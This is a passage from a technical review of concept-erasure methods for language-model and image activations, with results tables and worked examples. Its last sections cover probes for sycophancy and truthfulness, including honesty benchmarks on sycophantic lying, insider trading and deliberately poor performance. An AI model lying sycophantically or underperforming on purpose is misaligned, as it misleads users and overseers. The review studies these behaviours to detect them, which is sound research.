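| INLP | 14.1 (7 of 38) | 13.8 (7 of 39) | 13.7 (8 of 39) | 13.6 (8 of 39) |
| IGBP | 9.5 (4 of 37) | 9.4 (4 of 38) | 9.4 (4 of 38) | 9.4 (4 of 38) |
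| Obliviator | 4.3 (13 of 39) | 4.0 (13 of 39) | 4.0 (13 of 39) | 2.7 (17 of 39) |
| MANCE | 5.3 (13 of 35) | 2.0 (20 of 39) | 1.8 (24 of 39) | 1.6 (28 of 39) |
| MANCE+ | 1.4 (23 of 38) | 1.0 (25 of 39) | 0.7 (29 of 39) | 0.6 (30 of 39) |
| MANCE++ | 1.6 (19 of 33) | 0.0 (32 of 37) | 0.0 (34 of 38) | 0.0 (35 of 39) |

LEACE did very little damage, but a nonlinear probe could still recover much of the erased concept. With a damage budget of at least 3 points, MANCE++ reduced the probe to chance in most settings. With a 1-point budget, MANCE++ exceeded the budget in six settings, while MANCE+ leaked slightly less on average and reduced the probe to chance more often.

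The three concepts behaved differently. The next table gives the average accuracy of the nonlinear probe, using the 5-point budget for MANCE++.

| Concept | Floor | LEACE | LEACE and covariance matching | MANCE++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 56.0% | 69.3% | 56.3% | 56.0% |
| Gender | 53.9% | 74.3% | 68.7% | 53.9% |
| Safety | 51.0% | 73.2% | 62.5% | 51.2% |

LEACE followed by covariance matching erases sycophancy, but LEACE alone does not in every model, although Avitan and colleagues describe sycophancy as already solved by linear methods. After LEACE, the probe's accuracy for sycophancy was at the floor in all three Qwen models but 92% in Mistral 7B. Because covariance matching removes what remains, sycophancy seems to leak mainly through differences in variance along one or two directions, while gender and safety also leak in other ways. Gender was the hardest to erase within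 a tight budget, probably because it correlates with profession. MANCE++ reached chance in 3 of 13 models with a 1-point budget and in 12 with a 5-point budget. In the table's results, profession accuracy fell by an average of 1.4 points.

On photographs, the correlation between the erased attribute and the controls mattered more. With the least correlated controls and a 3-point budget, MANCE++ stayed within budget for all 40 attributes and brought 39 to chance. With the most correlated controls, it stayed within budget for 34 and brought 28 to chance.

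To test the manifold idea, Avitan and colleagues removed the restriction on where activations could move, but kept the initial LEACE and covariance steps and the repeated probing. This version left 9.8 points of leakage with a 3-point budget and stayed within the budget in only 30 settings. The comparison is confounded because they also replaced the limit on how far each activation could move with a single step multiplier, set to the average that MANCE++ had used. Using the same average can change how far each activation moves. Suppose two activations have components of 0.1 and 10 along the edit direction, and the limit allows each to move by 1. Their multipliers are 10 and 0.1, which average 5.05. Applying that average to both would move the first by about 0.5 and the second by about 50. The unrestricted version may therefore have done worse because some activations moved too far, rather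 than because they moved in the wrong directions.

The leakage test also has weaknesses. With Gemma 3 12B, the probe's accuracy for gender was 53.9% after LEACE, exactly the floor, but 60.6% after LEACE and covariance matching. The second set of activations is computed from the first and can't contain more information, so the first probe must have missed something. Avitan and colleagues used a small probe with brief training, and they apparently chose the best round using the test data. Choosing the round with the lowest leakage out of 60 favours any round in which the probe happened to train badly. They also had no separate data for training the probes, because they used one of their three splits to fit the eraser, one to decide when to stop training the probes, and one to test them.

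The finding that LEACE leaks holds despite these problems, because a successful probe proves leakage, but the zeros for MANCE++ are less convincing. The figures for Obliviator are uncertain because one of the paper's tables shows it staying within the 3-point budget in all 39 settings, and another shows it doing so in only 13.

MANCE is also slow. Fitting and applying it to one set of activations took about eight minutes on a fast GPU (an Nvidia B200), compared with 4 seconds for LEACE, 20 to 24 seconds for Obliviator and IGBP, and nearly five minutes for INLP. To edit new activations, MANCE has to find their neighbours among the stored natural ones, whereas LEACE only applies a fixed formula.

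### The conditional autoencoder

In October 2026, Simai and colleagues took a simpler approach. They trained an encoder to compress an activation into a code of 512 numbers, and a decoder to reconstruct the activation from the code and the concept label. Because the decoder receives the label separately, the code doesn't need to contain it. Training minimised the reconstruction error plus a multiple of the HSIC between the code and the label, and required no task labels.

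The mathematical argument concerns how much a code can keep. Let E be the code, X the activation and Z the concept. If E is computed from X and is independent of Z, the information it carries about X is

I(X; E) = H(X | Z) − H(X | E, Z),

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term depends only on the data. The second is the uncertainty about the activation that remains when both the code and the label are known, and perfect reconstruction reduces it to zero. A code that is independent of the concept and allows perfect reconstruction therefore keeps as much information as any code independent of the concept can.

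This argument also explains why Simai and colleagues use reconstruction instead of a high HSIC to protect other information. HSIC is a good test for independence but a poor measure of how much information two variables share. For example, multiplying a code by a very small number loses no information, but it can bring the HSIC between the code and the original activation close to zero.

A perfect code exists if the activation combines the concept with other content independent of it, and both can be recovered exactly. The opening example has no perfect code, because every value of x can come from either class. A code that allowed perfect reconstruction would have to distinguish all values of x, and their spread would then reveal the class.

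Simai and colleagues tested the method on biographies by erasing gender and measuring how much information about profession remained. The most common gender makes up 53.7% of the data. The Obliviator figures include versions with and without access to profession labels, at roughly the same level of gender leakage.

| Model | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy, autoencoder | Profession accuracy, Obliviator |
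|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | about 56% | 74% | 56–61% |
| GPT-2 | about 58% | 70% | 56–65% |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 57% | 76% | 50–70% |
| LLaMA 3.2 1B | about 63% | 81% | 66–74% |

On unedited BERT activations, a probe predicts profession with about 80.5% accuracy, so near-complete erasure lowers that accuracy by 6 or 7 points. This is a large improvement on Obliviator, though the comparison uses the best of five training runs for each method. Simai and colleagues did not compare the autoencoder with MANCE, and the two sets of results can't be compared directly because the autoencoder was tested against a stronger probe and MANCE had only 7,200 training examples.

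Other classifiers also recovered little gender information. A four-layer network, a support vector machine and a nearest-neighbour classifier predicted gender from BERT's activations with 54.3% to 56.8% accuracy. The same three classifiers predicted race with 52.9% to 57.3% accuracy on tweets balanced between two dialects. The nearest-neighbour classifier did best on race, so a test that used only neural networks would have missed some of the leakage.

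The permutation test gave a similar result. On the tweets, it detected dependence between the code and race in none of 20 samples of 1,000 inputs, 4 of 20 samples of 2,000, and 13 of 20 samples of 5,000. With unedited activations, it detected dependence in all 20 samples of every size. The autoencoder therefore makes race much harder to detect, but the code still depends on it to some extent.

### Is general nonlinear erasure intractable?

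*LEACE* conjectures that no general method can block every nonlinear classifier without damage, because erasing a concept is probably at least as hard as extracting it. If the concept were encrypted, for example, an eraser would first have to break the encryption. Knowing how the data were generated could help, because an eraser could then cut the link between the concept and the activation directly.

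The recent results don't refute the conjecture. MANCE has no guarantee against classifiers other than the ones used to test it. The autoencoder's guarantee applies only if the code is independent of the concept, and training doesn't ensure that. Both methods would fail on a well-hidden concept. Suppose the label is the product of 50 coordinates, each 1 or −1 at random. Ordinary probes would learn almost nothing and an HSIC estimate would be close to zero, so neither method would have a signal to use. But anyone who knew the rule could still compute the label from the activations.

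But the conjecture is about the worst case. There is no evidence that gender or sycophancy is hidden so thoroughly in networks trained in the usual way, and the recent methods removed most of what ordinary nonlinear probes could find, with a loss of a few points. At least for these concepts, nonlinear erasure does not have to ruin an activation in practice.

If the content worth keeping itself reveals the concept, no eraser can preserve all of the content and remove all of the concept, however much computation it uses. Simai and colleagues found that a prompt's topic alone predicts whether the prompt is toxic with 71.4% accuracy, where chance is 50%. Reducing the accuracy of toxicity prediction to chance would therefore require losing some information about the topic.

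They also studied this limit in a simulation with three hidden quantities, one of them tied to the concept with adjustable strength. Throughout, the concept could be predicted from the autoencoder's code only at chance level. As the tie grew stronger, the code gradually lost information about the tied quantity, which was unavoidable, but kept the other two almost intact.

### When the network is the reader

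The tests so far train a new classifier to recover the concept. This is the right test if someone, including an adversary, might train a new model on the erased activations. If the edited activation goes back into a frozen network, the test should be whether the network's existing weights respond to the remaining information.

Later layers could recover an erased concept. Two simple neurons can compute |x|, which is enough to recover the concept in the opening example, and in the galaxy experiment a concept became linearly readable again after one attention step. But a leak that a new probe can detect may have no effect on a network that never learned to use it. *LEACE* argues that networks represent many features linearly, so nonlinear erasure may be unnecessary. There is also evidence that networks learn to use differences in means before differences in covariance. If so, covariance differences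 are the nonlinear leaks that a trained network is most likely to use.

Simai and colleagues showed that an edit can change a frozen network's output as intended while making the original concept easier for a new probe to detect. They edited the final activations of Llama-2-7B on biographies to switch the gender of the next word. Adding a fixed vector, a common steering method, made the model prefer words of the new gender in 92.6% of cases. But new probes identified the original gender with 99.3% accuracy, up from 78.1% before the edit, probably because the direction of each shift depended on the original gender.

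The most direct test would put activations erased with LEACE and with MANCE++ back into the same model and compare its behaviour, controlling for how far each method moves the activations. Avitan and colleagues measured leakage only with probes, so their results don't show whether the 18 points of leakage left by LEACE affect what a language model does. The autoencoder is harder to test because its reconstruction errors alone damage the model's output. When Simai and colleagues repeatedly replaced the final activations of Qwen2.5-7B with decoded ones, perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under the model, rose from 3.44 to 2,807. Encoding and decoding without changing the concept did similar damage. Adding only the difference between two decoded versions, one for each value of the concept, kept the text readable, but this steers the concept towards a chosen value instead of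 erasing it.

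## Erasing a concept that is correlated with the task

LEACE leaves a linear score unchanged if the score is uncorrelated with the erased concept, and otherwise removes part of its signal. This is why professions became slightly harder to predict after LEACE erased gender from BERT's representations of biographies. MANCE likewise did worse when the control attributes correlated strongly with the erased one.

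Erasing a concept can help when the concept is unrelated to the task. In the collection of translated Swiss court decisions, for example, a document's language is unrelated to its subject. Kiepura and colleagues found that, on this collection, erasers fitted to k-means clusters matched LEACE fitted to the true language labels. Across five collections, the cluster-based erasers improved the embeddings' average performance on tasks such as finding related documents.

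Covariance can't distinguish a feature that encodes gender from one that encodes profession and merely correlates with gender. Kumar and colleagues argue that a good removal method should delete only features that would change if the concept changed, and should leave correlated task features alone. A method that achieves linear guardedness can't do this, because it must remove all linear correlation between the representation and the concept, including the correlation that comes from task features.

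### Two labels that usually agree

Let W now stand for the task label instead of the whitening matrix. Suppose W and the concept Z are each 1 or −1 with equal probability and have a correlation of 0.8, so they agree for 90% of inputs. The activation is X = (W, Z).

By the standard of Kumar and colleagues, the eraser should return (W, 0). But W averages 0.8 when Z is 1 and −0.8 when Z is −1, so a linear classifier could still predict Z from the first coordinate, and LEACE has to remove this difference too. The cross-covariance between X and Z, σ, is (0.8, 1) here. Because the second coordinate predicts Z perfectly, LEACE subtracts σZ from X and returns (W − 0.8Z, 0).

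| W | Z | Share of inputs | First coordinate after LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 45% | 0.2 |
| 1 | −1 | 5% | 1.8 |
| −1 | 1 | 5% | −1.8 |
| −1 | −1 | 45% | −0.2 |

The coordinate now averages zero in both groups of Z. For Z = 1, the average is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × (−1.8) = 0. The coordinate's sign still gives W, but its distance from zero has shrunk from 1 to 0.2 for the 90% of inputs where the labels agree.

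This matters because real activations are noisy. Suppose the coordinate also contains normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1, and erasure changes only the averages, as shown. Before erasure, inputs with different task labels are 2 apart on average, which gives an AUROC of 0.92 for the task. After erasure, (1, 1) and (−1, −1) inputs are only 0.4 apart on average. These pairs make up 81% of comparisons, and the overall AUROC falls to 0.67.

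The edit also does not hide Z from anyone who knows W. If x is the edited first coordinate in the noise-free example, then Z = (W − x)/0.8, so a linear classifier given x and W recovers Z perfectly. This is conditional leakage, which is information about the concept that remains among inputs with the same task label.

### Why no eraser can avoid the conflict

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* proves that the problem is not specific to LEACE. Let π₊ be the share of inputs with Z = 1 that have W = 1, and π₋ the share of inputs with Z = −1 that have W = 1. Their difference, β = π₊ − π₋, measures the association between the two labels. In the example, β is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

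Take any linear score computed from the erased activations, and suppose that it doesn't leak Z on average among inputs with the same W. Its average is then some number g₊ whenever W = 1 and another number g₋ whenever W = −1, whatever Z is. Averaging over W gives

g₋ + π₊(g₊ − g₋) for inputs with Z = 1, and
g₋ + π₋(g₊ − g₋) for inputs with Z = −1.

The two averages differ by β(g₊ − g₋). Linear guardedness requires them to be equal, so either β is zero and the labels are unassociated, or g₊ equals g₋ and the score contains no linear signal for the task.

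The earlier fairness example with nurses and surgeons was an instance of this result.

Stronger erasure doesn't resolve the conflict, because the same argument applies to the average of any bounded function of a score, such as the probability that the score exceeds a threshold. If the erased activations are fully independent of Z and β is not zero, every score that depends on W must also depend on Z among inputs with the same W. The nonlinear methods of Akbari and colleagues and Simai and colleagues aim for full independence, so the conflict would remain even if they achieved it.

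The theorem does not cover unassociated labels, but conditional leakage can occur with them too. If W and Z are independent coin tosses and the activation records only whether they match, the activation alone contains no information about Z, but together with W it determines Z exactly.

### Task-conditional LEACE

The proof leaves a choice between guarding Z across all inputs and guarding it among inputs with the same task label. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* proposes task-conditional LEACE for the second goal.

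Task-conditional LEACE splits σ into two parts. In the example, the covariance between X and Z among inputs with the same W is (0, 0.36). The remaining (0.8, 0.64) arises because W and Z vary together. LEACE removes the direction of the sum, (0.8, 1), whereas task-conditional LEACE removes only the direction of (0, 0.36). It returns (W, 0.8W), replacing the second coordinate with its best prediction from W. The mean squared change is 0.36, compared with 1.64 for LEACE.

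In real data, the covariance between the activations and Z can point in a different direction in each of the two groups defined by W, so the method may need to remove two directions. To find them, it gives LEACE a label with two columns, one for each value of W. Each column contains Z minus its group average for inputs in that group, and zero for all other inputs. Fitting requires Z and W for every example, but the finished eraser uses neither and applies the same formula to every activation.

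Task-conditional LEACE gives up guardedness across the whole population. In the example, a recipient can still guess Z correctly 90% of the time by guessing that it equals W. The edited activation contains only W, so it adds nothing to that guess. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* calls predicting Z from W alone imputation, and shows that it can reach an AUROC of at most 0.5 + |β|/2, or 0.9 here. An attacker who exceeds this limit must be using conditional leakage, but an attacker who stays below the limit may also be using conditional leakage.

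### Chest tubes in X-rays

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* tests both erasers on a realistic problem. A hospital wants to share embeddings of chest X-rays so that others can detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. Doctors often treat the condition with a chest tube, which is visible in the X-ray and reveals part of the patient's medical history. The hospital wants to hide the tube (Z) without hiding the diagnosis (W).

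The dataset contains 19,237 X-rays from Dunedin Hospital in New Zealand. Pneumothorax appears in 3,196 of them and a tube in 1,423, and 1,253 show both. The association β is 0.77, so the diagnosis alone predicts the tube with an AUROC of 0.886. The main image model was RAD-DINO, which produces 768 numbers per image. The researchers fitted the erasers on one group of patients, trained attackers on a second and tested them on a third. The attackers were a logistic regression and a neural network, and the table shows results for whichever did better in validation, unless logistic regression is specified.

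| AUROC for | No edit | LEACE | Task-conditional LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, all patients | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Tube, same diagnosis, logistic regression | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Pneumothorax, linear probe | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

From the LEACE release, an attacker could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis, with an AUROC of 0.771. Two common checks would have missed this. A linear probe tested on the fitting data scored exactly 0.5, as it must. An attacker without access to the diagnosis scored 0.804 overall, below the 0.886 available from the diagnosis alone, which would seem to show that the embeddings reveal nothing extra. But only about a fifth of the pairs compared in the overall score have the same diagnosis, so detection within a diagnosis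 has little effect on it.

Choosing by the same overall score would lead to the wrong eraser. Task-conditional LEACE appears to leak more, with a score of 0.857 against 0.804 for the other eraser, but the two are nearly equal among patients with the same diagnosis.

Only a small part of the conditional leakage is the linear kind that the theorem makes unavoidable. Logistic regression, which uses linear scores, reached only 0.606 after LEACE, and some of that leakage came from sampling error. When the researchers fitted LEACE directly to the embeddings being released, logistic regression scored 0.564 among patients without pneumothorax and 0.530 among those with it. Task-conditional LEACE lowered these scores to 0.502 and 0.483, which is about chance. Nonlinear information accounted for most of the other conditional leakage, and neither eraser is designed to remove it.

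The damage to the task was larger. LEACE lowered the linear probe's AUROC for pneumothorax by 0.176, and task-conditional LEACE lowered it by 0.042. The loss was mainly in patients who had both pneumothorax and a tube. Before erasure, the probe distinguished these patients from those with neither at an AUROC of 0.949, probably in part because it detected the tube itself. LEACE reduced this AUROC to 0.614, but it reduced the AUROC for untreated pneumothorax only from 0.886 to 0.808. The same effect appears in the worked example, where the pairs that follow the association end up closest together.

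A neural network's score on the same task fell by only 0.021, so LEACE had made much of the information about the diagnosis unusable by linear classifiers without deleting it. A linear eraser's damage to task performance and the protection it provides both apply mainly to linear classifiers.

Another defence, which uses the same calculation as oracle LEACE, made the leak worse by adding information about the tube. Among patients with the same diagnosis, a neural network's AUROC for detecting the tube rose from 0.877 on the original embeddings to 0.944 after the defence. With embeddings from another model, BiomedCLIP, it rose from 0.803 to 0.946.

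A serious limitation of the hospital data is that few images show a tube without pneumothorax. Each round had only 34 such test images, and task-conditional LEACE had about 100 from which to estimate a direction in 768 dimensions. This probably explains why logistic regression did slightly better against it than against LEACE.

### Eighty-five pairs of facial attributes

To test how the effects depend on the strength of the association, *Erasing the Wrong Thing* repeats the experiment with many pairs of labels instead of one. It uses CelebA, the labelled celebrity photographs mentioned earlier. The researchers chose 100 pairs of attributes in advance, treating one attribute in each pair as the task and the other as sensitive. They kept the 85 pairs with enough photographs of every combination. The association ranged from zero to 0.684, the value for smiling and high cheekbones. The embeddings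 came from four image models: CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and MAE. The researchers left the photographs of 80% of the people unused until the main experiment.

After LEACE, the average AUROC for the sensitive attribute among people with the same task label was 0.860 to 0.900, depending on the model. The advantage over chance was 91.5% to 97.3% of its original size. As with the X-rays, most of the remaining information was nonlinear. For CLIP, a logistic regression given the task label reached an AUROC of only 0.579. This rose to 0.619 for the one-third of pairs with the strongest associations, and the theorem predicts such an increase.

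Erasure also damaged the task most in the strongly associated pairs. The researchers split the linear probe's loss by whether the two people being compared share the sensitive attribute. Comparisons between people who don't share it accounted for 76% to 80% of the loss. The loss from these comparisons averaged 0.011 to 0.014 across all pairs and 0.031 to 0.039 in the top third.

The theory accurately predicts this loss before anyone fits an eraser. Suppose the task separates inputs by Δ standard deviations within each group of Z. If the scores are normally distributed with equal variances, LEACE changes the separation to (1 − β)Δ for pairs that follow the association and (1 + β)Δ for pairs that go against it. With β = 0.8 and Δ = 2, this gives the 0.4 and 3.6 in the worked example. A slightly more general formula, which lets Δ differ between the groups, explained 92% to 96% of the variation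 in measured losses across the 85 pairs.

Task-conditional LEACE removed about two thirds of the cross-group loss in the third of pairs with the strongest associations. It made almost no difference in the middle third, where the average association was 0.063. In the bottom third it did very slightly worse than LEACE, probably because it removes up to two directions instead of one. Across all 85 pairs, the improvement was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The evidence for the method therefore comes from strongly associated pairs, and the clearest evidence comes from one hospital.

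### SPLINCE

Holstege and colleagues keep the goal of guarding Z across all inputs but add a condition to protect the task. Their eraser, SPLINCE, must satisfy

P Σ_XZ = 0 and P Σ_XW = Σ_XW,

where Σ_XW is the cross-covariance between the activations and the task label. The first is the usual condition for erasure. The second leaves the covariance between every coordinate and W exactly as it was, so the average activations of the two task classes stay equally far apart. Among matrices that meet both conditions, Holstege and colleagues prove that exactly one changes the activations least.

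The optimality proof for LEACE extends to this case. In whitened coordinates, the conditions determine what the edit does to directions that covary with Z or W, and the change is smallest if the edit leaves all other directions unchanged. No solution exists if Σ_XZ and Σ_XW point in the same direction, because P would have to both delete and preserve that direction.

In the worked example, SPLINCE returns (1, 0.8) × (W − 0.8Z)/0.36. The table compares the first coordinate under the three erasers, except in the last column, which counts both coordinates. The sign of the first coordinate always equals W.

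| Eraser | Size when W = Z (90%) | Size when W ≠ Z (10%) | Gap between the averages for Z = 1 and Z = −1 | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1.6 | 0 |
| LEACE | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0 | 1.64 |
| SPLINCE | 0.56 | 5 | 0 | 4.56 |
| Task-conditional LEACE | 1 | 1 | 1.6 | 0.36 |

SPLINCE preserves the average signal for W partly by pushing the rare cases outwards. When W = 1, the common cases contribute 0.9 × 0.56 ≈ 0.5 to the average, and the rare ones contribute 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. For a general correlation ρ, the common cases move to 1/(1 + ρ) and the rare ones to 1/(1 − ρ), so the rare cases reach 100 when ρ is 0.99. A frozen network may handle such extreme values badly.

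The impossibility result also applies to SPLINCE. Because SPLINCE guards Z and preserves the linear task signal, some linear information about Z must remain among inputs with the same W whenever the labels are associated.

Holstege and colleagues report that SPLINCE did better than other erasers on biographies and on Winobias, a test of whether a model relies on gender stereotypes to decide whom a pronoun refers to. But they prove that its advantage over erasers that delete the same direction disappears if someone refits an unregularised linear classifier. In the example, both outputs are multiples of W − 0.8Z, so a new classifier can rescale its weights and compute the same scores from either.

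When a classifier is retrained on the edited activations, a penalty on large weights can preserve some of the difference between LEACE and SPLINCE. To output W − 0.8Z, the classifier needs a squared weight of 1 after LEACE, but squared weights totalling 0.08 after SPLINCE, because SPLINCE leaves larger values. A regularised classifier can therefore use the task signal with a smaller penalty after SPLINCE. The benefit is clearest without retraining, as when the edited activations go into an already trained classifier or the last layer of a language model.

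On the X-rays, retrained linear classifiers also performed almost identically after the two edits, with AUROCs that differed by at most 0.009. The classifiers were trained with a penalty on weights, but the researchers had rescaled every coordinate to the same variance, which reduces the effect of larger values. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* compares the two methods on Waterbirds, a set of photographs in which water birds usually appear against water and land birds against land. Erasing the background concept with either method lowered accuracy for the worst-performing combination of bird and background from 56.5% to 13.7%.

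Loss on that scale can be avoided. Reorganising the activations before applying LEACE, as described earlier, raised worst-group accuracy to 74.5%. This is consistent with the impossibility result, which limits average scores, not accuracy. In the noise-free worked example, a margin of 0.2 was still enough to classify every input correctly, so a stronger task signal or less noise can make up for a smaller margin.

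### Deciding which inferences to permit

Before choosing an eraser, a practitioner must decide whether people may infer the concept Z from the task label W. A hospital that authorises a recipient to diagnose pneumothorax has accepted that the recipient can guess who probably has a chest tube. Preventing that guess would make the diagnosis less accurate without protecting anything the hospital meant to keep private. Task-conditional LEACE suits this case if every combination of W and Z has enough examples.

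If an employer's past hiring decisions favoured men, a label based on those decisions will correlate with gender, and the employer may not want scores to reproduce the difference. Global guardedness makes the average score from any linear model equal for men and women, so LEACE or SPLINCE is appropriate despite the loss of accuracy. Fairness research draws the same distinction between statistical parity, which requires equal outcomes across groups, and equalised odds, which requires them only among people with the same true label.

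Among global erasers, SPLINCE is worth trying when the activations feed into a frozen classifier whose task is known. LEACE makes the smaller change and needs no task labels, so it is better when the activations serve many purposes or when someone will refit a linear classifier. If W and Z are only weakly associated, the CelebA results suggest that LEACE does little harm to task performance and that task-conditional LEACE offers no advantage.

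There are fewer options for defending against nonlinear attackers. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* offers no nonlinear eraser with a task-conditional goal, and suggests access restrictions and data-use agreements where such erasure isn't available. Existing global methods may remove less task information as models improve. Akbari and colleagues found that Obliviator preserved more of it in more capable models, whose activations kept concepts better separated.

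Allowing Z to be inferred from one task also doesn't allow it to be inferred from another. A hospital that shares embeddings for two diagnoses would have to fit task-conditional LEACE separately for each, and the two erasers would generally delete different directions. If they share no deleted direction, anyone who obtains both versions of a patient's embedding can combine them linearly and recover everything that either eraser removed.

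## Separating safety-relevant directions from capability

Safety researchers hope that traits such as honesty, sycophancy and harm-avoidance each occupy a few directions in a model's activations. If so, people could read or edit those directions without damaging the model's skills. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a version of this idea called persona vectors, each of which is the difference between a model's mean activation when it shows a trait and its mean activation when it doesn't. How far an activation lies along the vector indicates how strongly the trait is present, and subtracting the vector suppresses the trait. Adding it during fine-tuning (further training on a narrower dataset) is meant to stop the model from learning the trait, because the model no longer has to shift in that direction to fit the data.

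### What would count as separation

A trait that occupies only a few dimensions may share them with the model's capabilities. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) reports that the top ten principal components hold 60–70% of the information about misalignment in models that process images and text, but the models' skills could depend on those components too. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) finds that different examples of refusal push a model's weights in almost the same direction, but this doesn't show whether learning a skill would also push them that way.

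Separation requires that editing either the safety-relevant trait or the model's skills causes little interference with the other, as defined by the four subspace measures described earlier. The trait needs to survive changes to the skills because developers often continue training a model after its safety training. If learning mathematics changes the directions that encode harm-avoidance, the mathematics training can make the model less safe.

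The tests should include tasks that were not used to find the directions, and should measure behaviour as well as what probes can detect. MANCE, for example, brought nonlinear probes for sycophancy and safety close to chance with little damage to one control concept each, but its tests did not measure what the models then wrote. The tests should also not require perfect separation when a trait correlates with a skill. For example, honest answers are more often correct, so the impossibility result for correlated labels applies to honesty and correctness.

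### Agreement, sycophancy and praise

The clearest case of low interference comes from Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*. They gave models sums and simple factual questions with a user's claim about the answer, using only questions that the model answered correctly without the claim. They classed agreement with a false claim as sycophantic and agreement with a correct claim as genuine. They also inserted exaggerated praise for the user into some responses, and computed a difference-in-means direction for each of the three behaviours.

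In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were nearly identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99 (1 means two vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are perpendicular). By layer 25, the similarity had fallen to about 0.07. The praise direction stayed nearly perpendicular to both throughout. Adding the sycophantic-agreement direction made the model agree with false claims much more often, while genuine agreement and praise hardly changed. Steering the other two behaviours was similarly selective, and the pattern was the same in two smaller models.

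Reducing one kind of sycophancy may therefore leave another unchanged. The main experiment is better evidence that steering can cause sycophancy than that it can remove it, because the unsteered model almost never agreed with false claims. Vennemeyer and colleagues also found the behaviours separable in multi-turn conversations where the user applied pressure without stating a claim. But the separation of three social behaviours from one another does not show that any of them is separate from a skill such as programming.

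### Many kinds of truth

Truthfulness is harder to test because it covers so many kinds of statement. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, propose that a model has some truth directions that work for every kind, some that work for one kind only, and others in between. They tested this on the following data:

| Data | Contents |
|---|---|
| Definitional, empirical, logical and fictional truth | About 1,200 true and false statements of each kind, such as "Peter Pan can fly" |
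| Ethical truth | 4,000 short descriptions of actions, each judged wrong or not wrong |
| Sycophantic lying | Science and mathematics questions on which the model changed its answer to match a user's |
| Expectation-inverted lying | True and false statements following a request to pretend to be dishonest |
| Honesty benchmarks | The model's own responses in scenarios about insider trading, role-play and deliberately poor performance |

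The sycophancy set uses questions asked twice, first without context and then with a biography that presents the user as an expert and states the user's answer. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the main model, switched to the user's answer 8.5% of the time. Each switch is paired with a control that has the same question and biography, but in which the model kept its original answer. In the expectation-inverted set, the user asks for false statements, so a true statement counts as the lie.

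The probes were logistic regressions trained on the activations at layer 33, averaged over the tokens of each response. Tested on the same kind of data they were trained on, they had AUROCs above 0.95. Probes trained on one of the five basic kinds of truth also worked on the other four, but on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lying they scored about 0.55, close to chance. The probe trained on expectation-inverted lying scored about 0.28 on the basic kinds. It had probably learned literal truth partly in reverse, since its training data labelled true statements as lies. A single probe trained on all the data together did well on every kind.

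Joint training on several kinds of truth can produce a probe that works on all of them even if the model computes nothing that corresponds to truth in general. Suppose true and false empirical statements lie at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), while honest and sycophantic answers lie at (0, 1) and (0, −1). A probe trained on either pair cannot separate the other. The direction (1, 1) classifies all four points correctly, but it is only the sum of two unrelated directions. The success of joint training is therefore not enough to establish Ying and colleagues' conclusion that a general truth direction exists even though probes trained on one kind of truth may fail to find it.

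### Erasing one kind of truth

Ying and colleagues used a version of INLP to find directions of different generality. They began with five rounds on all the data together. The first probe was 85% accurate on logical statements and 100% accurate on insider trading. They then removed directions shared by smaller groups of datasets, though the paper's text and appendix give different numbers of these. The directions they found last, for individual datasets, mostly classified their own dataset well and the others with near-chance accuracy. INLP tends to find many readable directions, which is useful here, though it is a drawback for erasure.

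The researchers used LEACE to look for directions shared by some kinds of truth but not others. They erased one of the five basic kinds, retrained a probe on each dataset, and tested every probe on every dataset. Accuracy on the erased kind fell to chance, as LEACE guarantees for the data it is fitted to. Probes for the remaining kinds still worked almost perfectly on their own data, so none of those kinds depended on the erased direction. Some probes that had worked on a different kind before the erasure now failed on it, while others still worked, so the erased direction had linked only some pairs of kinds.

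Ying and colleagues then looked for the simplest set of shared subspaces that would reproduce these results. Most of the capacity was in subspaces shared by three to six datasets, with less in those shared by all or used by only one. The group sizes are approximate because the calculation assumes that erasing one kind of truth with LEACE removes everything it shares with any other kind, but LEACE removes only one direction when the label is true or false. Suppose ethical truth lies along u, definitional truth along v, and logical truth along u + v. Erasing logical truth removes the u + v direction, but a probe can still detect ethical truth along u − v.

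### Measuring whether two probes agree

The ordinary cosine similarity between two probes turned out to be a poor guide to whether one would work on the other's data. It was near zero for most pairs, including definitional and empirical truth, where transfer was almost perfect. Ying and colleagues used the Mahalanobis cosine similarity instead. For probe weights w_A and w_B and the covariance matrix Σ of the test data, it is

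w_AᵀΣw_B / √(w_AᵀΣw_A · w_BᵀΣw_B).

Mahalanobis similarity gives more weight to directions in which the activations vary more. Suppose the first of two coordinates has variance 100, the second has variance 0.01, and the probes are (1, 10) and (1, −10). Their ordinary cosine similarity is −0.98, which suggests that they are nearly opposite. Their Mahalanobis similarity is +0.98, because the second coordinate varies too little to have much effect on either probe's score. In the real data, fewer than 200 of the 8,192 dimensions carried most of the variation. Mahalanobis similarity explained 98% of the variation (R²) in AUROC when probes trained on one dataset were tested on another, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity.

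This near-perfect fit is partly to be expected. The formula is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, and one of the probes was trained on that kind of data and is almost always right, so any probe whose scores follow it closely must also do well. The measure also requires labelled examples from the test domain, so it can't predict failure on a new kind of lie. The fit does show that a low ordinary cosine similarity between a safety direction and a skill direction is weak evidence that they are separate. The steering results for sycophantic and genuine agreement are therefore more convincing than the cosine of 0.07.

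### Post-training and steering

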